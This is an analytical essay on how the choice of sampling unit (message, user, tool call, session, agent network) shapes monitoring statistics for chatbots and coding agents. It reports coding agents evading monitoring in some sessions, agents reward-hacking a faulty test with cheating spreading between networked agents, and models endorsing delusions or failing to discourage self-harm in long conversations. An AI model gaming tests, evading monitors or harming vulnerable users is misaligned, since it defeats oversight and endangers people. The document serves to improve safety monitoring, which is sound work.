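The study's most worrying result is that disempowerment potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. This result came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, not from the random sample. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time and rated ones for longer, so Sharma and colleagues drew more than 500,000 rated conversations, month by month. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, as did the amplifying factors.

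These conversations are a self-selected sample, since it includes only those that users chose to rate. They also differ from ordinary traffic. The study's first model kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations as potentially relevant to disempowerment, compared with 7.35% of the random sample.

A difference of this kind could create a trend only if it changed over time. Suppose 1% of all conversations have moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and users rate 2% of those conversations and 1% of all others. The potentially disempowering conversations then make up 2.0% of the feedback. If Claude improves at everyday tasks and users stop complaining about simple mistakes, they might rate only 0.5% of the other conversations. The share in the feedback would nearly double, to 3.9%, while the share in actual use stayed at 1%. Sharma and colleagues mention this explanation, along with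 the possibility that users became more willing to disclose their problems.

A change in topics cannot account for the whole increase in disempowerment potential. People did give more feedback on high-risk topics such as relationships, but disempowerment potential also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the rise took several months. The evidence is compatible with a real increase in harm but does not establish one.

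Feedback can also miss harm that users don't recognize. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. They did so less often than usual when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret. A provider that looked for harm mainly among complaints would therefore tend to find users who already knew something had gone wrong and miss those who still believed what the assistant had told them.

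To measure the trend properly, Anthropic could rate a new random sample of conversations every month, then delete the conversations and keep only the totals. Those totals would show whether the share of affected conversations was rising, but not whether the same people were affected each month. To learn that, Anthropic would have to follow accounts over time. Its August 2026 appendix indicates that its research programme did not yet support such studies, and that each study used its own random sample.

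## Usage statistics by message, conversation and user: ChatGPT, Copilot and WildChat

OpenAI also draws a new random sample each month for Signals, its public statistics on ChatGPT use, so the data can show changes in overall use but not whether individual users have changed how they use it. For the release of 26 October 2026, it classified 1,000,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and September 2026. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 32.2% of messages in September were for work, down from 51.6% in July 2024.

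The sample covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex lowers the work share even if they now use AI more for work. This may partly explain why technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of messages over the same period, a drop that Rijo (2026) describes in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

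### What a share of messages means

Knowing that 32.2% of ChatGPT messages are about work doesn't tell us how many users bring work to it, or what share of the typical user's messages are about work. At the mid-2025 average of 25 messages per user per week, 32.2% is about eight messages. Every user could be sending eight work messages a week, or 8% of users could be sending 100 each while the rest send none.

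OpenAI's wording sometimes makes it unclear whether a figure describes messages or users. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to complete a task at work as outside it. The figures are shares of messages, so a minority who draft documents all day could produce the same ratio even if most people used ChatGPT the same way in both settings. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) is also an analysis of messages, but it switches to users when it reports that more than half have typically feminine names.

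OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports healthcare use by both message and user. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, but one in four weekly users sends at least one such message each week. At 25 messages per user per week, each person who asks about health sends about five health messages a week. More than 40 million people ask on a given day and about 200 million in a given week, so the average person who asks does so on about 1.4 days of the week.

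Health questions therefore come from many people, a few messages at a time, like harm B on the invented platform. If one in ten of the people who asked got one dangerous answer, that would affect 20 million people a week, but only about 0.1% of the messages users sent would have led to one. (OpenAI also puts healthcare at "billions of messages each week", although 5% of 20 billion is only 1 billion. It may have counted the assistant's replies as well, or chosen the phrase loosely.)

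The way OpenAI draws messages may also affect the work share. Its earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, put non-work messages at 53% in June 2024 and above 70% a year later. In the current series, they rise from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. The earlier study drew only one message per conversation. If conversations about work tend to be longer, drawing messages directly would raise the work share. This could explain the higher work share in the current series, but so could other differences between the datasets.

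### Two samples of Copilot users

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled the same traffic by conversation and by user to find out whether people change how they use an assistant. They used conversations from the English-language interface of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, between January and September 2024. The data did not mark anyone's first conversation, so they removed everyone who had used Copilot before April and treated the remaining users as new.

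The first sample contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day between April and September, or 175,061 in all. For the second, the researchers grouped users by the number of days on which they had used Copilot, with one group for each number from one to 49 and a last group for 50 or more. They drew about 250 people from each group and included every conversation those people had held, which gave 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users.

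The second design is stratified sampling. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample of 11,905 users would have contained few heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson drew equally from 50 groups so that about half of the sample had been active on 26 or more days. Conversations in this sample average 6.0 messages, counting both the user's and Copilot's, compared with 4.6 in the daily samples, as one would expect if heavy users hold longer conversations.

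The drawback is that the sample gives less information about light users. People who used Copilot on only one day are the largest group of users, but the sample included only about 250 of them. If a problem affected one in 1,000 of these people, the sample would have a 78% chance of containing no cases.

### Weighting days and users

To compare activity levels, Hicke and Tomlinson averaged each measure over a user's conversations on each day, then over that user's active days, and finally over the users in each group. Each user counts equally within a group, and each active day counts equally for a user, so one unusually busy day does not dominate a person's average. If someone has one conversation on Monday, about work, and nine on Tuesday, none about work, their work share is 50% when each day counts equally but 10% when each conversation does.

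These averages describe each group, not Copilot's users as a whole. To recover the whole population, an analyst would apply inverse weighting, with each user who was active on d days counting as

(all users active on d days) / (sampled users active on d days)

A simplified example uses three groups and 10 million invented users.

| Days active | All users | Sampled users | Weight | Share showing a sign of risk |
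|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9,000,000 | 2,500 | 3,600 | 1% |
| 11–25 | 800,000 | 3,750 | 213 | 2% |
| 26 or more | 200,000 | 6,250 | 32 | 6% |

In the unweighted sample, 3.8% of users show the sign. Weighting corrects the estimate to 1.18%, the true figure for the population. By Kish's measure, the weighted sample of 12,500 users is about as precise as 3,070 users drawn directly, because the estimate depends mainly on the 2,500 light users. Applying the same weights to all of each sampled user's conversations would give a rate per conversation.

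### Heavy users, from the first conversation on

Copilot's heavy users (active on 26 or more days) held more conversations per day than its light users (1–10 days). They also sent more messages per conversation, wrote longer sentences and talked about different topics.

| Share of conversations | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% |
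| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Pornographic content | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Pornographic content made up three times as large a share of conversations for light users as for heavy users, so not every sensitive topic is more common among heavy users.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first and last quarters of each Copilot user's active days. People who became heavy users were already different from others early on, and most individuals changed little. Messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The clearest change was that people settled into routines, covering 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in their last quarter than in their first.

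Heavy users also seemed to complete more of their tasks, but the label behind this result is unreliable. A language model judged whether each task was completed, and the two researchers checked 300 of its labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They agreed with each other on only 62% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Much of their disagreement was over conversations with no real task, such as one where the user only typed "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete a request was.

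The same check shows how much a sampling scheme can change a result. One researcher agreed with the model on 39% of the 300 conversations and the other on 52%. They had drawn 100 conversations for each of the model's three labels, even though the model rated most conversations overall as completed. When the sample was reweighted to match the real mix of labels, the estimated agreement rose to 81% and 72%, respectively.

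### A population that changes while its members do not

The daily samples changed much more than the individuals did. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% and more complex research from 12.7% to 19.2%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that population changes were about 3 times as large as the corresponding individual changes, and differences between activity levels were about 10 times as large.

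Over the six months, the number of user messages per conversation in the daily samples grew to about 1.5 times its starting level, but conversations became shorter among people who used Copilot on 11–25 days. Someone monitoring only the pooled conversations would conclude that people were being drawn into longer exchanges.

Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the overall trend to the arrival of new users. Among people who had used Copilot on one to four days, those who started later differed from those who started earlier in the same direction as the overall trend.

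This comparison shows that arrivals differed, but not how much of the trend that difference explains. Removing everyone who had used Copilot before April could also have created part of the trend. Suppose that every day 100 new people use Copilot once and never return, while two other new people become regulars who return every fourth day on average, and that each visit is one conversation. Regulars account for 2% of conversations on the first day. After six months there are about 360 of them, and they account for nearly half of each day's conversations. The pooled conversations would look more and more like those of heavy users, although no individual had changed and the same mix of people arrived each day.

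The data end in September, which creates a similar problem when comparing users by starting date. Someone who began in mid-September and used Copilot on four days looks like a light user but may have later become a heavy one. This probably has a smaller effect, because heavy users are rare among new users. Neither problem affects the finding that individuals changed little, since that comes from comparing each person's earlier and later use.

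A provider can measure how much a changing mix contributes by dividing accounts into groups. If s is a group's share of conversations and h is the rate of some sign of risk within it, the change in the pooled rate is

sum of (average s × change in h) + sum of (average h × change in s)

where each average is taken over the two dates. The first sum reflects changes within groups and the second reflects changes in the mix. Suppose light users' share of conversations falls from 80% to 60%, and their rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. Heavy users' share rises from 20% to 40%, and their rate rises from 5% to 5.2%. The pooled rate goes from 1.8% to 2.74%, but only 0.13 of the 0.94 points come from changes within the groups. Retraining the assistant because it seemed to be making people worse would be a response to the wrong problem.

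However, Hicke and Tomlinson point out that the average change may be near zero because users' changes in different directions cancelled out. A few people could also have changed a great deal without moving the average much. The results also come from a search engine's chatbot in 2024, so people who use today's assistants for companionship or long projects may change more.

### Experience on ChatGPT and Claude

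OpenAI's findings from a sample of ChatGPT accounts seem to contradict the Copilot result, but the two studies measured different things. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months. Hicke and Tomlinson numbered only the days on which someone used Copilot, so a person who went from using it one day a week to every day would show no change if each day's use looked the same. OpenAI counted messages over 28 days, which captures such an increase.

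OpenAI's count of tasks is also cumulative, so it cannot fall. Someone who tries five kinds of task in the first month and one new kind in each of the next five months has doubled their total, even if they use fewer kinds each month than at the start. Growth in OpenAI's count is therefore compatible with Copilot users settling into routines. OpenAI excluded banned users, so its figures cannot show whether people who abuse ChatGPT do so more as they gain experience.

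*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) grouped conversations from one week in February 2026 by how long ago the user had signed up. Conversations with users who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference was 3 points within the same narrow tasks and 4 after further adjustments for factors such as model and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical from the start and that people who found Claude unhelpful may have left. The Copilot study gives some support to the idea that early adopters were different from the start, because its heavy users differed from others early on, although heavy users and long-standing users are not the same group.

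Personal use rose from 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, partly because more casual users signed up. At Copilot, by contrast, newcomers brought more complex tasks. How usage shifts depends on who joins, so a provider cannot assume that later users will resemble either its current heavy users or its current light users.

### Sampling each person separately

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) describes a survey linked to usage data, with up to 20 sessions sampled from each of about 9,700 respondents. The cap stops someone with 500 sessions from counting 25 times as much as someone with 20. Anthropic also dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions, since so few would give a noisy picture of a person's habits. This removes the lightest users, and weighting cannot restore them to the sample.

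In the same report, 23% of respondents worked in management, but management accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Counting respondents in one figure and sessions in the other explains at most part of the gap, because the 23% describes people's jobs and the 4% describes the tasks they brought to Claude. A manager who asks for help with a spreadsheet adds to the first figure but not the second.

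OpenAI publishes some figures for Codex by user, which can't be added directly to the message shares in Signals. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise, in the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. This measure follows the any-message rule, so it rises with the number of requests as well as with their difficulty.

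### WildChat and the users it represents

Researchers outside these companies rarely have access to such records, and many use WildChat instead. Users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Researchers have since used the data to study chatbot users, train models and build benchmarks.

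Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of tasks and subjects in WildChat with the mix among Copilot users, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, this is

½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they differ.

| WildChat compared with | Tasks | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's light users | 0.34 | 0.28 |
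| Copilot's heavy users | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat therefore resembles Copilot's heavy users more than its light users, but still differs from both. Even among WildChat's light users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations, compared with 5.1% among Copilot's light users, and creative writing made up 21.6%, compared with 3.5%.

This difference affects tests of safety classifiers on WildChat. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations about programming or creative writing, perhaps because code resembles hacking and fiction contains violence, and 0.5% of all others. It would wrongly flag about 1.0% of conversations by light users of WildChat but 0.6% of those by light users of Copilot. The test would also give too little weight to errors on subjects that are rare in WildChat, such as travel or shopping.

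Reweighting WildChat by activity would not solve this, because its light users are unusual too. Reweighting by subject to match Copilot's mix would correct the example above, but the analyst would still be assuming that people who found a chatbot on a developers' site write about travel or illness the same way as everyone else.

Automated traffic adds another distortion. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in the dataset began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. One such template, which set up a chatbot persona called Zexy, appeared 200,698 times. Sampling by conversation counts each appearance separately, even if they all came from a single operator. Most of this traffic arrived after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left later conversations out of their main analysis.

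WildChat also has no accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson treated each hashed IP address (a scrambled version of the number that identifies an internet connection) as a user. After they removed addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks, 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses remained, or about 1.4 per address. Many people probably appear as several light users because their address changed, while others may share one address. This could explain why WildChat's heavy and light users seemed so similar. It does not affect the comparison of WildChat's overall mix with Copilot's, because that comparison doesn't depend on who wrote each conversation.

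## Coding agents, sampled by tool call, turn and session

WildChat lacks accounts, and companies can also lack the information to link records in their own traffic. Thousands of Anthropic's customers build agents on its public API, through which their software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic receives every request but can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same session. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

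Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used different units for the API and Claude Code. From the API, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random. In Claude Code, it timed each turn and linked the turns into sessions. In both analyses, Claude labelled the data through Clio, and staff could check the labels only against internal data.

### A million tool calls, one at a time

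For each sampled call, Claude read the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point, but not what the agent did next.

| Label | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | nearly 50% |
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| Some human involvement | 73% |
| Irreversible action, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

The 73% is an upper bound on human involvement, because Anthropic's check of the labels found that Claude sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. When Claude labeled no human as involved, it was nearly always right.

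Anthropic acknowledges that deployments with many sequential calls are "overrepresented relative to deployments that accomplish their goals in fewer actions". How much this matters depends on how unevenly calls are spread across sessions, and in other datasets the spread is very uneven. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from one week in June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls, but the mean was 43.6, and a tenth of sessions had more than 111. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The median session had 25 calls, and the mean was 101. The longest 1% of these sessions had at least 1,438 calls each, and so accounted for at least 14% of all calls.

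Software engineering could therefore make up a much smaller share of agents' tasks than of their tool calls. Suppose a coding task takes 50 calls and any other task takes five. If each kind accounts for half of the calls, there are ten other tasks for every coding task, and coding is 9% of tasks. The Decoder based its headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on the 50% figure. That figure shows that most other industries generate few calls, but an industry with few calls could still have many agents doing short tasks.

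Human involvement may be more common when measured by task than by call. On the API, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. If these were the only two kinds of task, complex tasks would have to make up 70% of calls for the overall rate to be 73%. If each complex task had 50 calls and each simple one had five, complex tasks would be 19% of all tasks, and the average task would have human involvement in 83% of its calls. The rate per call is lower in this example because longer tasks have less human involvement, so size and rate have a negative covariance.

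### Irreversible actions by task

An irreversible action matters to the person whose task it was part of, so the share of tasks that include one is at least as useful as the share of calls. The two are related in the same way as OpenAI's rates by user and by message:

share of tasks = share of calls × (mean calls per task) / (irreversible calls per affected task)

Suppose a task takes 50 calls on average and never includes more than one irreversible action. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, then 40% of tasks would include an irreversible action. Fifty is realistic for coding agents, since Copilot's mean is 43.6 calls and *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agents on GitHub, averages 45.6 calls per session. But Anthropic published neither input to the formula, and other plausible values give very different results.

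| Mean calls per task | Irreversible calls per affected task | Share of tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 40% |
| 50 | 10 | 4% |
| 9 | 1 | 7% |

The second row might describe agents that send emails in batches. The third uses the earlier example's mix of long coding tasks and short other tasks, which averages about nine calls per task. The formula requires the mean rather than the median because a few very long tasks supply many of the calls. An analyst who used Copilot's median of 13 would calculate 10% of tasks instead of 35%.

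These percentages are not rates of harm. For example, an email to a customer is irreversible even if the user asked for it and it was correct. Anthropic also could not tell whether an action really happened, and it believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

The difference between the two rates can be measured in data that keep sessions whole. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to make public. Agents used a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, in only 0.4% of tool calls, but in 28% of Claude Code sessions. The first figure covers all the agents in the dataset, and Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the data. A sample of tool calls would make skills look much rarer than a sample of sessions would.

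According to Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions in the SWE-chat dataset. These sessions average about 111 tool calls, so if each affected session had one evasive call, 0.017% of calls would be evasive. A reviewer who read 10,000 random calls would expect to find fewer than two. Reading about 90 whole sessions, which contain the same number of calls, would not be expected to turn up more cases, but it would show what the agent did before and after each one.

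SWE-chat's sample of sessions is biased because it includes a session only when the developer commits code linked to it. It therefore misses many sessions that went so badly that the developer discarded all the work. About 16% of the sessions come from one repository, which belongs to the company behind the logging tool.

### Turns and working time

Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code turns and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

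A rare long turn makes up a larger share of an agent's working time than of its turns. Suppose 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes. The short turns total 44,955 seconds and the long one lasts 2,700, so the long turn is 0.1% of turns and 5.7% of working time. Because of this length bias, a monitor that sampled random moments would land in the long turn 57 times as often as its share of turns would suggest. A monitor that drew 1,000 turns at random from a large platform with this mix would have a 37% chance of drawing no long turns.

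This example understates the effect because it leaves out all turns that last between one and 45 minutes. Liu and colleagues report a median Copilot turn of 63 seconds and a mean of 396 seconds. The mean is slightly above the 90th percentile, so a small minority of long turns must take up most of the time.

These figures also depend on the choice of unit. Liu and colleagues give the median number of model calls per turn as 3 in their text and 4.5 in a table. A fractional median is unusual for a count, so the table probably averages the turns within each session and then takes the median over sessions. A session with 100 turns would then count as much as a session with one turn.

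Tool calls also vary widely in duration. Zhu and colleagues found that calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but took 85% of the time spent on calls. A sample of calls would therefore be almost all short calls, while a sample of the calls running at a given moment would be mostly long ones.

Resource use can differ from session counts in the same way. When a session grows too long for the model to read in full, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent may lose details or instructions. On Copilot this happened in 7.8% of sessions but affected 44% of the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). A team that counted only sessions might therefore underestimate how much of the model's work the summaries affect.

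The 99.9th percentile of turn length is a flawed measure of how long people let agents work, because an influx of short turns lowers it. Suppose Claude Code handles a million turns a day and exactly 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all short, the long turns become one in 2,000 and the 99.9th percentile falls, although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic suggests something similar as one reason for a slight decline after mid-January, when the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks. Counting the turns longer than 45 minutes would avoid this problem.

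### Approvals and interruptions

When Anthropic did its February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

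The two rates have different denominators because full auto-approval is set for a whole session, while an interruption stops a single turn, and a session can contain several turns. To compare the rates, an analyst has to convert one to the other's unit. If each session has four turns and interruptions are independent, interrupting 5% of turns means interrupting at least once in 19% of sessions, and interrupting 9% of turns means doing so in 31%. The Decoder correctly reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of work steps alone, but they may still step in during almost a third of their sessions.

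Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in strategy. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That may well be true, but the interruption rate could rise per turn and still fall per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study, found that each prompt set off about 5 actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If these numbers also applied to new and experienced users, 5% of turns would be one interruption per 100 actions, and 9% of turns would be 0.75. People would be interrupting more of the turns but supervising each action less closely. (The later study rated how well someone understood the task, which is different from how long they had used Claude Code, so this is only an illustration.)

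The experienced users were also unusually heavy users from the beginning. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Copilot's heavy users differed from others early on. Part of the increase in auto-approval may therefore reflect who reaches 750 sessions rather than what people learn from experience.

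These figures are already out of date, because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve them one by one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with new figures, which count four different things.

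| Finding | Percentage of |
|---|---|
| Users approve 97% | permission prompts |
| Users reject 39% | plans that Claude presents for approval |
| 25% start with permission checks switched off | interactive sessions |
| 62% have switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | users |

The 62% figure is much higher than the 25% partly because it follows the any-message rule, which counts someone who clicked "don't ask again" once the same as someone who never sees a prompt.

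A 97% approval rate suggests that people click through prompts by reflex, and an experiment supports this. Of 1,053 paid testers who were each shown one clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Averaging over prompts in real use could therefore give a lower refusal rate than averaging over testers. In a session with 200 prompts, 150 come after the fiftieth, when people pay the least attention, and these long sessions account for a large share of all prompts.

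Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison carries over to all sessions only if the systems flag both kinds about equally often. For example, if they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode ones, the rates among all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. On the other hand, auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, which gives each session more chances to go wrong, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode more than one per session does.

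### Who supplies the actions

The later Anthropic study, from June, covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports results by session. A typical session had about four turns, with around 10 actions per turn. Claude rated the user's expertise separately for each session, so an experienced engineer could count as a beginner when asking about an unfamiliar programming language.

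Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" when Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Sampling by action instead of by session would give less weight to the people who have the most difficulty. If novice and expert sessions were equally common and had the same number of prompts, experts would supply 71% of the actions, because each of their prompts sets off more of them. If 19% of troubled novice sessions and 6% of troubled expert sessions ended in the user giving up, the overall rate would be 12.5% when weighted by session and 9.8% when weighted by action. The real gap between these two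 overall rates might be larger, since people who give up probably send fewer prompts.

Some people appear in the sample more than once, so Anthropic clustered the errors in its regressions by user, which serves the same purpose as the design effect.

The study leaves out non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". In these sessions, a program typically starts the agent and nobody watches it work. The February figures on turns and interruptions also cover only interactive sessions, so neither study shows how Claude Code behaves when no one is there to interrupt it.

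### Groups of agents

When agents work in teams that read each other's output, as they increasingly do, even a whole session may be too small a unit to sample. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating passes from one agent to another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report the fault if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test anyway. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

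Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for several rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted agent first cheated, and 30% did three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

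Suppose a provider runs many such agents and inspects a random sample. If half have a cheating neighbour, the sample will correctly show that about 23% of agents cheat on average. But it would show the same if every agent had a 23% chance of cheating regardless of its neighbours. The provider would need to retrain the model or change its instructions if agents cheat independently, but if cheating spreads, it could also isolate the first cheater or stop agents from seeing each other's cheats.

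A larger sample of single agents would not help much, because it would still include few neighbouring pairs. Among a million agents with six neighbours each, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about three such pairs. The provider could instead draw 143 agents at random and inspect each with its six neighbours, which yields at least 858 neighbouring pairs from about 1,000 agents. The estimate of the overall rate would be less precise, because neighbours resemble one another.

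A sample spread evenly over the rounds would give a cheating rate somewhere between 11% and 30%, which hides the rise over time. Showing that one agent influenced another also requires knowing the order of events, because two neighbours who both cheat may simply be working on the same problem, one that makes cheating easy.

Vaid's other experiments make it much more likely that the influence is real, because they changed what agents saw while keeping the problems the same. When the record of a teammate's work contained one cheat labelled as accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends on the model.

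Catching individual cheats did not stop cheating from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A provider that counted only accepted work would have recorded almost no cheating at the first step. Warnings worked better, with 12% of agents cheating after three rounds in networks where the honest agents warned that the test was faulty, compared with 30% without warnings.

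The unit also affects how much evidence these experiments provide. Vaid reports 20,111 agents, but counts each agent once per round. The network experiment accounts for 9,167 of that total, but had only 2,292 agents in 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours. Vaid says the design had little power to detect such a difference, as one would expect when comparing a few networks rather than thousands of independent agents.

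It is also unclear how often cheating would spread in real use. Vaid planted the first cheater in every network, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Sampling whole sessions would catch some of this. In 48% of SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to another agent, and the session record can show what passed between them. It would not show an agent in one session leaving a cheat in a shared code repository and an agent in another session copying it the next day. To find that, a provider would have to link sessions that involve the same files. Anthropic cannot yet link the requests within a single session on its API.

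## Risks that show only over long or repeated conversations

Linking records also matters in ordinary chat, because some risks show only over hundreds of messages or several conversations. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the day a California couple sued the company over their son's suicide. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

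In that example, the model behaves worse late in the conversation. Length can also matter when the model behaves the same throughout, because the evidence of risk may be spread across many messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes this case, in which each message seems harmless but the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, is worrying.

A monitor that judges replies one at a time can catch a bad reply late in a conversation, as long as its sample includes late replies. When the evidence is scattered across messages, none of which would count as positive alone, the monitor has to read the whole conversation or everything the user wrote recently.

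### Replies late in a conversation

If a provider plots its failure rate against each reply's position in the conversation, the curve can rise even if length has no effect on the model. Suppose 1% of conversations are with people in crisis, and these last 200 replies and have a failure rate of 5% throughout. The rest last 5 replies and have a failure rate of 0.5% throughout. The overall rate is then about 0.5% at the third reply and 5% at the hundredth, because only the conversations with people in crisis last that long. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to give a model the same message with more or less of the conversation before it.

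*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, related to their chatbot use. The researchers cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 that clearly showed a behaviour of interest, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which another model judged. The next test again used the original transcript, so the tested model never saw its own earlier replies.

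The experiment on length tested GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation added before each window. In windows where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no messages added and in 41.1% with 350 added.

The judge scored every reply in a window, including replies to messages that may not have called for any discouragement, so these figures are not rates of dangerous answers. In the windows that tested whether a model would help with self-harm, GPT-5.4 never helped without the extra context.

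A long conversation might change a model's replies simply because it contains more bad replies to imitate. To separate this from length, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

y = α + β₁(N/100) + β₂(p/0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, N is the number of extra messages, and p is the share of earlier assistant replies that showed the behaviour. β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same.

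| Behaviour | Effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Relationship claims, such as professing love | about +6 points |
| Delusional content, such as claiming to be sentient | about +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | about −4 points |
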